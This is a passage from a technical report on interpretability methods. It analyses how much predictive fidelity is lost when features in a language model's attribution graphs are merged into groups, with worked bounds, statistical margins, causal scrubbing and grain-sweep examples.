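If d is a metric, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Since this holds for every intervention, it also holds for the largest and average errors. The total error is therefore at most the pruning error plus the merging error.

Some common error measures are not metrics because they violate the triangle inequality. Under squared error, predictions of 0 and 1 are 1 apart, as are predictions of 1 and 2, but predictions of 0 and 2 are 4 apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also violates the inequality, but the Jensen-Shannon distance derived from it satisfies the inequality.

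If we measure the pruning error on individual components instead of groups, simplifying the results must also not increase the distance between them. The Jensen-Shannon distance satisfies this condition, because applying the same deterministic map to two distributions never increases it. For other distances, Beckers and colleagues show that an error of α before an exact abstraction can become kα after it, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction increases the distance. For example, if pruning shifts each of ten features by 0.1 in the same direction, the largest shift in any feature is 0.1, but their total shifts by 1. Here k is 10, even though merging introduced no error of its own.

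Scoring the final answer as right or wrong avoids both problems. Suppose the ungrouped graph predicts the network's answer wrongly on 10% of tests, and merging changes the graph's prediction on 5% of them. The grouped graph must then be wrong on between 5% and 15% of the tests, so the merging loss is between −5 and +5 percentage points. A researcher can measure the 5% using only the two graphs, and so can bound the merging loss before running any interventions on the network.

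The merging loss can be negative because errors sometimes cancel. Zennaro and colleagues prove this with a sequence of three models in which the first and last are identical and the middle one differs, so each step has an error but the two steps together have none. A merging loss near zero could therefore mean that merging changed almost nothing, or that it broke some predictions and happened to repair about as many others.

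The errors of individual arrows do not add up in this way. In another of their examples, X affects Z both directly and through Y, but the simplified model has only the chain from X to Y to Z. It can be exactly right about the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. The Dallas graph has the same structure, with a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer, so a diagram without the shortcut could pass a separate test of each arrow and still mispredict the effect of suppressing "Dallas".

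Zero error when two variables are changed separately does not imply zero error when both are changed at once. The computation needed to check every combination grows quickly with the number of groups. With eight groups, there are 6,050 ways to choose one set of groups to change and another to observe, not counting the choice of values to set.

### Maximum or average

Zennaro and colleagues use the maximum error as a robust, worst-case measure, though they also allow averages. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also defines the overall error as the worst case over all interventional distributions. A worst-case measure is attractive when a rare failure would be serious, since an average can hide it.

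But the worst case may never occur. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model that uses the average temperature would predict very badly, but no ordinary heater works like that. They therefore define an expected error, which averages over prompts and over the different low-level ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each is. In the table of "Texas" activations, the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same total but errors of 0 and 3. If the network produces the first pattern 90% of the time and the second 10%, the expected error is 0.3.

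Even this version takes the maximum over high-level interventions. IIA, the accuracy measure for interchange interventions, drops that maximum too. It is one minus the average error, where a right prediction has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 1. A graph that fails on one test in a hundred has an IIA of 99% and a maximum error of 1, the same maximum as a graph that always fails. The maximum is informative only with a graded distance. Beckers and colleagues suggest reporting how often the error reaches a threshold β that the researcher considers serious, a compromise that could be useful for circuits.

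The choice of which interventions to test can matter as much as the choice between maximum and average error. In a second simulation, Zennaro and colleagues selected an abstraction for predicting how environmental changes affect lung cancer. When they minimised the maximum error over a broad set of causal interventions, the predictions of the detailed and simple models differed by 22 to 28 percentage points. When they counted only interventions on direct causes, the gap was 12 to 18 points. The gap was larger with the broad set because the abstraction also had to fit interventions that were irrelevant to the question.

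The distance should also match the task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the Jensen-Shannon distance counts predictions of 94 and 12 as equally wrong, because neither is 95. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose actions with a simplified model, and instead uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the number line. The two errors would then be 1 and 83. The paper uses this distance to show that the expected rewards of an action and its simplified counterpart differ by at most the consistency error plus the change caused by translating the rewards themselves.

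They also show that zero consistency error does not guarantee that the best action in the detailed model translates to the best action in the simple model. A translation that swaps the labels of both the treatments and the outcomes can be exact and still turn the best treatment into the worst. If a grouped graph is used to decide which group to steer, its outcomes should therefore keep their original values.

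### What a sample of tests can bound

When researchers run only a sample of the possible tests, Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average error in the sample is likely to be from the true average. For N independent tests with errors between 0 and 1, the probability of a gap of t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). Setting this to 5% gives the margin

t = √( ln 40 / (2N) )

With 1,000 tests the margin of error is about 0.043, so if the observed IIA is 90%, the true IIA is between about 86% and 94% with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests, and a margin of 0.01 requires more than 18,000.

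If no test fails, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.0099, so 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Neither result bounds the worst case. If the graph's prediction fails for one intervention in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss every failure about 90% of the time, no matter how large the errors are. Geiger and colleagues could rule out failures in their hand-built network only because they checked every combination.

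The margin for a merging loss is also wider than the margin for one accuracy. On each test, the difference between the two graphs' scores can be −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice that of a single score, so Hoeffding's margin doubles to about 0.086 with 1,000 tests. With this margin, a measured loss of 5 percentage points is not distinguishable from zero. If the two graphs rarely disagree, a statistical test that uses this fact will give a narrower interval.

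These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the researcher fixed the grouping beforehand. Birardi and Paulo's 2,450 swaps between state capitals are not independent, because they reuse the same 50 states. If they were, the margin would be under 3 points, but only 25 pairs can be formed without using a state twice, and 25 tests give a margin of 27 points. The swaps cover every pair of states, so the wider margin matters only for claims about other places. Searching for a good grouping also widens the margin. For the best of 100 candidates, all scored on the same 1,000 tests, a standard correction raises it from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

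### A bound for merging members into their sum

For a linear target, which adds up its weighted inputs, we can bound the worst-case error with algebra instead of sampling. The derivation is original to this report and applies only to linear targets.

Suppose a group has n members with activations aᵢ and weights wᵢ into the target. The merged graph keeps only the total activation and multiplies it by the mean weight, w̄. This is the prediction we would get by spreading the total evenly over the members. If ā is the mean activation, the error (truth minus prediction) is

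Σ wᵢaᵢ − w̄ Σ aᵢ = Σ (wᵢ − w̄)aᵢ = Σ (wᵢ − w̄)(aᵢ − ā)

The last step is valid because the deviations wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero, so subtracting ā from every activation changes nothing. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|error| ≤ n · σ_w · σ_a

where σ_w and σ_a are the standard deviations of the weights and activations across the members.

For example, two merged components might have weights of 3 and 1 and activations of 2 and 0. The mean weight is 2 and the total activation is 2, so the merged graph predicts 4. The true value is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. The deviations from the mean are 1 and −1 for both the weights and the activations, so the formula gives an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Both standard deviations are 1, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, equal to the error.

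The error for a group of n members equals n · r · σ_w · σ_a, where σ_w and σ_a are the standard deviations of the members' weights and activations, and r is the correlation between the weights and activations. The bound on the size of the error is n · σ_w · σ_a, which a group of two always reaches. For fifty members with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the bound is 50, but the error is only 5 if the correlation is 0.1. The error is zero if all members have the same weight or all have the same activation. Scaling every activation by one factor scales the error by that factor.

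The bound also extends to prompts that nobody has tested. A standard deviation is at most half the range of the values. If the weights run from w_min to w_max and the activations stay between 0 and some ceiling A, then

|error| ≤ n · (w_max − w_min) · A / 4

In the two-member example with a ceiling of 2, the bound is again 2. It holds for every prompt and every intervention that stays within the ceiling, but it may be too loose to be very useful for a large group with very different weights.

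Using a merged weight c instead of the mean weight w̄ adds n(w̄ − c)ā to the error. When the "Texas" features have activations of 3 and 1 on one prompt, the mean weight of 1.25 leaves an error of 1.5, and a weight of 1.625, fitted to that prompt, removes it. On another prompt, where the activations are 1 and 3, the mean weight is off by 1.5 and the fitted weight by 3.

We can also read the merged graph as an exact description of a slightly different network, in which every member has the weight w̄. Beckers and colleagues prove more generally that when a high-level model comes from a partition and approximately describes a low-level model, it exactly describes some altered low-level model with the same variables.

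A nonlinear threshold can break the bound. Suppose the target outputs its full input when that input exceeds 5, and 0 otherwise. In the two-member example, the true input of 6 produces an output of 6, but the predicted input of 4 produces 0. The error is 6, three times the bound. With a threshold of 7, both outputs would be 0 and there would be no error. If the target instead output only the excess over 5, the outputs would be 1 and 0, and the error would stay within the bound because such a function never enlarges a difference in its input.

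For an attribution graph, the bound therefore applies to a feature's total input, not to its activation or anything further downstream. It also relies on frozen attention patterns, because an intervention that changes where the model attends will also change the weights.

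## Whether moving a group together shows that its members behave alike

Most of the joint interventions described so far multiply every member of a group by one steering factor. If the model responds as the grouped graph predicts, that does not show that the members do the same job. Differences between members hardly matter on the second view of groups, which requires only the predicted response, but they matter a great deal on the causal abstraction view, because they can make the same summary mean different things on different prompts.

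### What a single steering factor can test

For a target that adds up its weighted inputs, a single steering factor cannot reveal any difference between the members. The argument for this is original. Suppose two members have activations a₁ and a₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ into the target. The merged graph keeps only their total activation, and we choose the weight c of the merged edge so that it is right on this prompt:

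c = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

Multiplying both activations by M changes the true contribution to M(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂). The merged graph predicts c · M(a₁ + a₂), which equals the true contribution for every M and every pair of weights.

The members can even have opposite effects on the target. With weights of 10 and −8 and activations of 3 and 1, the true contribution is 30 − 8 = 22, the total activation is 4, and c is 22/4 = 5.5. Ablating, doubling and reversing the group give contributions of 0, 44 and −22, all of which the merged graph predicts correctly. Steering the two members together, by any factor, would not reveal that the second one suppresses the target.

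Values from another input can expose the difference. If the activations there are 1 and 3, the total is still 4 and the merged graph still predicts 22, but the true contribution is 10 − 24 = −14. In general, let p be the first member's share of the group's total activation on the original prompt, p′ its share on the other prompt, and T the total on the other prompt. Then

error (truth minus prediction) = (w₁ − w₂) · (p′ − p) · T

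which here is 18 × (0.25 − 0.75) × 4 = −36. An error needs both a difference in the members' weights and a change in their mix. A single steering factor never changes the mix, so the middle term is always zero.

Medicine has a well-known case of the same problem. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes research on total blood cholesterol, which is the sum of two types with opposite effects on heart disease. Studies of the total have reached contradictory conclusions. Two patients with the same total can have very different mixes, so the total is unsurprisingly a poor predictor of heart disease.

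If every test multiplies a group by one factor and measures only the effect on the group's immediate targets, the measured merging loss will be zero however bad the grouping is. This problem affects the arrows that Ameisen and colleagues draw, because they sum the members' contributions on one prompt. Measuring two steps downstream is more informative, because scaling the "Dallas" features changes the "Texas" features by unequal proportions. The mix inside the "Texas" group can then shift, and the arrow leaving that group can be wrong.

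A better set of tests would copy the members' activations from prompts with different mixes. The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" would be a good source, since no single feature is active on all of them. Before intervening, a researcher can also measure how much the mix varies. If it hardly varies, differences between the members' weights will rarely cause errors on ordinary prompts.

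### Moving some members and not others

The most direct way to compare members is to change them one at a time. Members have different activations, so a fair comparison uses the effect per unit of activation. For the earlier "Texas" features, with activations of 3 and 1, ablating the first removes 6 from the target's input and ablating the second removes 0.5. The effects per unit of activation are therefore 2 and 0.5, which are the two weights.

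This works less well for large groups, where one member's effect may be too small to measure, as in Birardi and Paulo's Mark Zuckerberg test. A researcher can instead divide the group in two, move each half separately and compare the effects.

A researcher can try all ten ways of splitting a six-member group into two threes. Random halves of a much larger group will usually have similar effects even if its members are very different, because the differences average out. For example, if half of fifty members have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, most random halves will have an average weight close to 1. It is more informative to split such a group where we suspect a difference, such as between early and late layers or between two token positions.

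### Joint effects and the sum of single effects

Another possible test compares the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone. In these invented cases, two members feed one target, and the last four columns give the change in the target's output:

| Contributions | Target's response | First ablated | Second ablated | Sum | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
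| 4 and 4 | Adds them | −4 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| 7.5 and 0.5 | Adds them | −7.5 | −0.5 | −8 | −8 |
| 6 and −5 | Adds them | −6 | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 and 4 | Adds them, up to a maximum of 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| 4 and 4 | Outputs the total only if it exceeds 5 | −8 | −8 | −16 | −8 |

The sum equals the joint effect in the first three rows, although the members are alike in only one of them. In the last two rows, the members are identical, but the sum differs from the joint effect. Comparing the two therefore shows whether members interact, not whether they are alike.

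In the third row, the members' effects mostly cancel. Moving the group as a unit changes the output by only 1, so the group looks unimportant even though each member has a large effect. To detect this, we can divide the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the single effects. The result is about 0.09 (1/11), compared with 1 in the first two rows.

The two members in the fourth row are redundant. Ablating either one alone barely changes the output, because the other can almost replace it. Geiger and colleagues define one variable as causally dependent on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the other variables. Both members count as causes under this definition, because removing the second lowers the output by 4 when the first is already ablated. A researcher should therefore ablate each member twice, once with the rest of the group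 intact and once with the rest ablated.

Members that work in a chain could also produce the pattern in the last row, where the single effects add up to more than the joint effect. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made of only Copenhagen features. If the signal needs every link, removing any one will stop it, and the single effects will add up to several times the joint effect. Grouping members that promote each other will tend to produce groups like this. Cross-layer transcoders simplified the graph by reducing the whole chain to features in layer 1, but the network may still repeat the step in several layers.

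A mismatch can also reveal a missing step. Suppose a feature is active whenever two numbers add up to 5, and its input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature active on both of the first pair must also be active on at least one of the second, even though neither adds up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to show that a model cannot compute a general sum feature in one step. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of inputs, and they found such features in the graph. If an annotator left these features out, changing both numbers at once would have a different effect from the two separate changes added together.

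### Components that take over from others

Redundancy is harder to find when a backup component does little until another component fails. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes an imaginary model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 is switched off, it uses module 3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting module 2 to zero therefore makes it appear to do nothing. Replacing its activation with the one it has on another, randomly chosen input lowers performance significantly, because the model still uses module 2 and gets the wrong information from it.

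The appendix describes this example as somewhat unrealistic, but researchers have had to allow for redundancy in real circuits too. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports that, in the project that traced how a model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, the validation criteria were meant partly to ensure that the circuit included all the redundant nodes with a similar role. Ablating nodes one at a time could easily miss these.

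Ameisen and colleagues also considered whether inactive components might become active and dampen an ablation's effect. In the three graphs they plotted results for, relatively few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect. This is mild evidence that such compensation was uncommon in those graphs. However, their method held MLP outputs fixed for a few layers after each ablated feature. It also froze attention patterns throughout, so an attention head could not have compensated by attending to a different token.

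Group size also complicates comparisons of joint effects. On the acronym prompt, a factor of −1 had only a minor effect for the group "say _A", and the researchers had to use −5 to see a clear one. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while groups like "say D_" have six. The weaker effect therefore does not show that the single feature matches its label less well than the six match theirs.

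### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests directly whether activations are interchangeable. A researcher first states a hypothesis as a small graph and matches each of its nodes to a part of the network. If two inputs give a node the same value, the matching part's activations on one should be able to replace its activations on the other. Activations that the hypothesis treats as unimportant should be replaceable with those from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can:

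1. Pick a random reference input and start at the output node.
2. For each important part that feeds the current node, pick a random input that gives the part's node in the small graph the same value as the reference input does.
3. For all the unimportant parts that feed the current node, pick one other random input and use their activations on it.
4. Treat each input chosen in step 2 as the new reference, and repeat back to the start of the network.
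5. Compute the output from the replaced activations, average the loss over many such runs, and compare it with the original model's loss.

To apply this to a graph with a "state" group, we can replace the group's activations on the Dallas prompt with those from a prompt about Houston. If the group carries only the state, the model should still answer "Austin".

The appendix scores a hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered:

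(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_random is the loss after shuffling which correct answer goes with which output. If L_random is 6, the model's own loss is 2 and the loss after scrubbing is 3, the hypothesis recovers 75%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and the appendix warns that it means little as a fraction.

To test a group of components that compute one feature, a researcher can take their replacement activations from the same input or from separate ones. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and hypothesised that two of its attention heads both test whether a sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses and whether it starts with an opening one. Taking both heads' activations from one sequence tests the heads as a unit, while taking them from two different sequences that agree on these conditions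 tests whether each head carries the result in a form that does not depend on the other head.

The second test can fail even when merging loses nothing. Suppose one "Texas" feature has activations of 4 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Houston prompt, another has 0 and 4, and both connect to the target with a weight of 1. If we take both activations from the same prompt, the target always receives 4. If we choose a prompt for each feature independently, it receives 0 a quarter of the time and 8 a quarter of the time. The total activation still exactly determines what the target receives, so a researcher should not count this failure as merging loss.

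An incorrect hypothesis can also get a good score, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the method tests only which inputs a part of the network treats as equivalent. If we switched the names "Texas" and "California" in the hypothesis, the same replacements would be allowed and the score would not change. An interchange intervention between prompts about different states would expose the mistake, because the algorithm would predict the wrong capital.

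A hypothesis can also pass because it allows few replacements. If every prompt gave a node its own value, the only allowed replacement would be the prompt's own activations, and the network would run unchanged. A high score is therefore more impressive for a hypothesis that allows many replacements. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while monitoring the score.

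Comparing average losses can hide errors too. If the original model has losses of 1 and 3 on two prompts and the scrubbed model has losses of 3 and 1, the hypothesis gets a perfect score although the behaviour changed on both. Similarly, in the appendix's analysis of a neuron that represents two variables at once, scrubbing moves the errors caused by the overlap onto different examples while the average loss stays roughly the same. The appendix's reason for using averages is that matching the full distribution would require explaining noise in the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for explaining a model's overall performance, but for merging loss we want to know whether the graph predicts the output on each prompt.

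### Paths that exist only in the merged graph

Merging can also create a path along which nothing flows. Suppose component A feeds b₁, component b₂ feeds C, and there are no other connections. If we merge b₁ and b₂ into a group B, the merged graph has a path from A through B to C.

For example, suppose b₁ copies A's activation of 4, b₂ is always 2, and C is three times b₂, or 6. The total activation of B is 6, so the fitted arrow from B to C has a weight of 1. Ablating A reduces B's total from 6 to 2, and ablating B reduces C from 6 to 0, both as the graph predicts. Both arrows pass, but the graph also predicts that ablating A will reduce C to 2, when C actually stays at 6. This is an extreme case of the earlier problem with mixes, because A affects only b₁, but we fitted the weight from B to C to a mix of 4 from b₁ and 2 from b₂.

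Wahl and colleagues study merged graphs of this kind, in which one group has an arrow to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. They call one group an apparent cause of another if a directed path leads from the first to the second in the merged graph, and a true cause if a directed path leads from some member of the first to some member of the second in the original graph. A group with a direct arrow to another is always a true cause of it, but a group connected only by a longer path may not be, in which case intervening on it might not change the other group.

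They prove that every apparent cause is a true cause if two conditions hold. The first is that any loop in the original graph lies within one group. This is always true of a network whose components form no loops. The second applies to each pair of arrows W → Y → Z. Every member of Y that receives input from W must either send output to Z or have a directed path within Y to a member that does. In the example, b₁ breaks this condition, and adding a connection from b₁ to b₂ would fix it.

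Since layers run in order, information inside a group can only flow from earlier layers to later ones. If "Dallas" fed only the "Texas" feature in layer 20 and "say Austin" received input only from the one in layer 4, no connection inside the group could link them. If all the members are in one layer and cannot feed each other, every member that receives input from W must itself feed Z.

The condition applies to every receiving member because checking one link at a time is not enough. Suppose the original graph has two separate chains, a → b₁ → c₁ and b₂ → c₂ → d. Merging the b's and the c's gives a path A → B → C → D. The original graph has paths matching A → B → C and B → C → D, so testing every two-arrow stretch would reveal no error, even though no original path runs from a to d.

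Groups with many internal connections are safer to merge. Wahl and colleagues cite experiments on random graphs with small groups, in which merging often implied a nonexistent dependence if the original graph was sparse, but rarely if it was dense. This matters for circuits because pruning an attribution graph with default settings reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500, according to Ameisen and colleagues. They prefer to group members that promote each other, which helps but does not guarantee that each receiving member has a path to a sending one. The theorem also does not account for the strength of connections. Before pruning, weak edges might connect nearly everything, so a path could satisfy the condition and still carry almost no signal.

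The simplest test for an invented path is to ablate A and measure C. This test is useless if the layers held fixed in a constrained-patching experiment include B, because B cannot respond. If A also has a direct arrow to C, the result will be ambiguous, so the experimenter must also record the activations of every member of B while A is ablated, then copy them into a normal run. In the example, b₁ becomes 0 and b₂ stays at 2, so C does not change, which means A has no effect on C through B.

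Each member should be copied separately. If we instead multiply the whole group by one third, so that its total falls from 6 to 2, then b₂ falls to 2/3 and C falls to 2, exactly as the merged graph predicts. The test would then pass even though the path does not exist. Wahl and colleagues describe a similar problem with observational data. If two variables both depend on W₁ + 2W₂, they remain related when the average of W₁ and W₂ is fixed, but not when W₁ + 2W₂ is fixed. A weighted total can therefore be a much better summary than a plain one, provided that all the targets use similar weights.

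### Must the members be alike?

Defenders of joint interventions can reply that most of these tests check claims they never made. Ameisen and colleagues think that one feature often supplies only part of a step in the computation. Parts of a mechanism can do different things, and the claim that a group makes the model output "Austin" is about their combined effect. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that requiring a component to be necessary for the output is too restrictive, because several mechanisms often contribute in parallel. A redundant feature can be an important part of the explanation even if ablating it alone has little effect.

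This is a good reply to anyone who treats unlike members as proof of a bad group. If the network always activates two features in the same proportion, a difference in their weights will cause no errors on ordinary prompts, and separating them would only clutter the graph. But the reply defends a narrower claim than the one a reader is likely to take from an arrow between two boxes. The tests support different claims:

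| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scale all members by one factor | The group as a whole has the predicted effect on this prompt | Whether the members have similar effects |
| Copy all members from inputs with other mixes | The summary and arrow weights also hold for those mixes | Whether each member could replace another |
| Move single members or halves | The parts have similar effects per unit of activation | Whether the parts interact |
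| Compare the joint effect with the sum | The members do not interact in this test | Whether the members have similar effects |
| Causal scrubbing, members sampled together | Inputs with the same label are interchangeable for the group | Whether the label has the right name |
| Causal scrubbing, members sampled separately | Members can take their values from different inputs with the same label | Whether the label has the right name |
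| Ablate an earlier group, then copy the middle group's members | The path through the middle group carries a real effect | Whether the same path matters on other prompts |

The first test is enough for the claim that suppressing the "Texas" group makes the model lose track of the state on the Dallas prompt. The claim that the model generally finds state capitals through a "state" group also needs the second and last tests, repeated across prompts, because other cities will activate the group's members in different proportions.

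## How coarse a grouping can be before its predictions fail

The tests in the previous section apply to one grouping at a time. To find out how far merging can go, a researcher can run them on a series of groupings, from one component per group to all components in a single group. This is called a grain sweep, and it produces a curve of merging loss against the number of groups.

### Running a grain sweep

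Losses at two grains are comparable only if nothing else has changed, so most of the choices come before the first merge:

1. Fix the set K of kept components, the prompts, the interventions and the output that the graph must predict.
2. Run the interventions on the network and store the results.
3. Choose one rule for summarising a group, such as its total activation, and one rule for setting the weight of an arrow.
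4. Score the graph with every component as its own node.
5. Merge the two groups whose merger costs least, recompute the arrows and score the graph again. Repeat until one group is left.
6. Plot the loss at each step against the number of groups.

The network only has to run once, because its responses don't depend on how its components are grouped. Testing every grouping is impractical, since there are 4,140 ways to partition eight components and about 10⁴⁷ ways to partition fifty. Merging components step by step tests far fewer groupings and produces nested partitions, in which each coarse group is a union of finer ones. Choosing merges by their test scores is a form of fitting, so the final curve should be computed on prompts that weren't used to choose the merges.

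It makes sense to start with the finest grouping because merging is hard to undo. Patel and colleagues tell their annotating model to prefer two narrow groups to one vague one, since a later phase can merge groups but cannot easily recover lost distinctions. The finest grouping is also trivially accurate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts a simpler causal model as a faithful interpretation of a circuit if its output stays within some error η of the circuit's. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which the paper acknowledges is not very useful. A sweep from fine to coarse groupings measures how much we can merge before the error exceeds η.

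### Why merging cannot help the best predictor

Let F be the list of summaries for the fine groups and C the list for the coarse groups, and suppose we can compute C from F. Totals have this property: if two groups have totals of 3 and 4, the merged group has a total of 7. Any rule h that predicts the output from C then also works from F, because we can compute C first and apply h to it. The best rule for F must be at least as good, so

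min over f of E[ loss(Y, f(F)) ] ≤ min over h of E[ loss(Y, h(C)) ]

where Y is the output and E is the average over a fixed distribution of tests. Along nested partitions, the loss of the best predictor can therefore stay level or rise, but never fall.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biological neurons. Many models treat a neuron as a single point and replace all the contacts between two neurons with one effective weight, although different arrangements of contacts can give the same weight. The paper uses the data-processing inequality, which implies that a summary of some variables never holds more information about anything else than the variables themselves do. It also warns that the success of a coarse description is not evidence against a finer one. For a circuit, a flat part of the curve shows only that some distinctions made no difference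 in these tests.

If the abstraction is exact at first, its fidelity can start to fall only when a merge joins states with different effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that an exact constructive abstraction cannot join such states.

Measured curves can still fall, for at least three reasons. One is that the coarse summary may not be computable from the fine ones. Suppose a group counts as "on" when its total exceeds 5. Two groups with totals of 3 and 4 are both off, but the merged group has a total of 7 and is on, so merging has added information that the two separate summaries didn't contain.

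A real graph's weights are only estimates, so merging members can make its predictions more accurate. Suppose two members each have a true weight of 2, but the graph gives them weights of 1 and 3. If their activations are 4 and 0, their true contribution is 8. The ungrouped graph predicts 4, while a merged graph with the average weight of 2 predicts 8. The merging loss is negative here because averaging removed an error in the estimates.

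Third, the prediction target may change with the coarseness of the grouping. If each graph has to predict only the values of its own groups, the task is easier for a coarser graph.

### Eight members and one target

A constructed example shows what a sweep might look like. Eight members feed one target with weights 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, −2 and −2. Their activations vary independently with variance 1 each, so the variance of the target's input is the sum of the squared weights, 60. Each group's summary is its total activation, and the best weight for its arrow is the average of its members' weights. The unexplained variance is the sum of the squared differences between each member's weight and its group's average.

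| Groups | Best partition, by weight | Unexplained | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every member separate | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | {4, 4}, {3, 3}, {1, 1}, {−2, −2} | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | {4, 4, 3, 3}, {1, 1}, {−2, −2} | 1.7% | 50% |
| 2 | {4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1}, {−2, −2} | 15.6% | 60% |
| 1 | All together | 70% | 70% |

Going from eight groups to four loses no fidelity, and the next merge loses almost none. Fidelity collapses at the last merge, when the members with negative weights join the rest. A researcher who can tolerate 5% unexplained variance would stop at three groups, and one who can tolerate 20% would stop at two.

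The cost of each merge has a simple formula. Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ members, with average weights w₁ and w₂, adds

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · (w₁ − w₂)²

to the unexplained variance. For the last merge this is (6 × 2 / 8) × (2.67 + 2)² ≈ 32.7, or 54% of the total.

Opposite signs don't in themselves increase the loss, because the formula contains only the difference between the averages. Merging the 1s with the −2s, which have opposite signs, would have added 9 units of unexplained variance, barely more than the 8.3 added by merging the 1s with the larger weights. If we add 2 to every weight, so that none is negative, a single group still leaves 42 units of variance unexplained, but these are now only 30% of the total because the target's input varies more. Opposite signs make the collapse look worse because the members' effects cancel in the average, so the merged arrow explains little of the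 variance.

The random column is a baseline. With random groups, each merge adds 10 percentage points of loss on average, so loss rises linearly. At four groups, the partition loses 0% and random groups lose 40%, which is good evidence that the partition reflects real structure in the circuit. At one group the two losses are equal, because there is only one way to put every component in the same group.

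Curves from separately computed clusterings can have bumps, where adding a group increases the unexplained share. Running spectral clustering separately for two and three groups generally doesn't give nested partitions, and the algorithm may group members by something other than their effects on the target. Suppose the three-group run puts the 3s with the −2s because they respond to the same words, giving {4, 4}, {3, 3, −2, −2} and {1, 1}. This leaves 41.7% unexplained, compared with 15.6% for the best two groups. The clustering algorithm causes this bump, so it isn't evidence about the network. Curves that use the best partition for each number of groups have no bumps, because splitting a group of the best two-group partition gives three groups that do at least as well.

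### Pruning curves are not merging curves

The nearest thing to a published sweep is the pruning experiment by Ameisen and colleagues. They pruned the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" at four thresholds, which correspond very roughly to the share of influence on the output that they kept:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per node dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
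| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Dropping a node at the end lowers fidelity about ten times as much as dropping one at the beginning, but there is no sudden collapse. We would expect this from an algorithm that drops the least influential nodes first.

The curve for dropping nodes can't replace a merging curve, because a dropped node contributes nothing while a merged one still counts towards its group's total. In the eight-member example, keeping the four members with the largest weights and dropping the rest leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, while merging the eight into four pairs leaves none. Merging can also leave far more unexplained than dropping does. With weights of 10, 1 and −1, dropping the last two members leaves 2% unexplained, but merging all three leaves 67%.

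*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares a circuit made of neurons with one made of larger nodes for the same behaviour. Both keep about 70% of their units (825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons and 371 of 528 nodes). When only the circuit was left running, the neuron version scored 0.24 and the node version 0.35. The coarser circuit's higher score does not contradict the argument about nested partitions, because the two circuits keep different parts of the network. K is therefore not fixed, and the gap is not a merging loss. When a cruder method was used to estimate importance, the neuron circuit scored −0.35 and favoured the wrong answer. *CircuitKIT* attributes this to noisy gradients at fine grain, which suggests that averaging over members could sometimes help a real graph.

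*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored 75 circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of each source node in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The coarser evaluation scores higher because it leaves more of the network running.

### Grain in the addition and "during" studies

Two experiments on real features suggest where merging would start to make predictions worse. In the addition study by Ameisen and colleagues, suppressing either final-digit group for 36 + 59 gave a wrong answer (98 or 91) with the correct tens digit. The reverse experiment suppressed the groups for "about 30" and "about 59", which weakened the pathway for the size of the sum but not the final-digit pathway.

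Suppose we merged everything the model represents about the number 36 into one group. The merged graph could still predict that suppressing this group makes the answer 95 less likely, but not that one part of the group affects the answer's final digit and another affects its size. The merge therefore loses fidelity only if the test measures how the answer changes, rather than just whether it changes.

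Merging successive steps would also hide differences between their effects. Reversing the features that combine a 6 with a 9 made the model's answers vary over a range of about 5, while reversing the later features for sums ending in 95 made them vary over a wider range.

Nobody scored a merged version of this graph, so the loss from merging is unknown. A test on exact answers might underestimate it, because the finer graph already failed to predict the answer of 91 and merging could not make that prediction worse.

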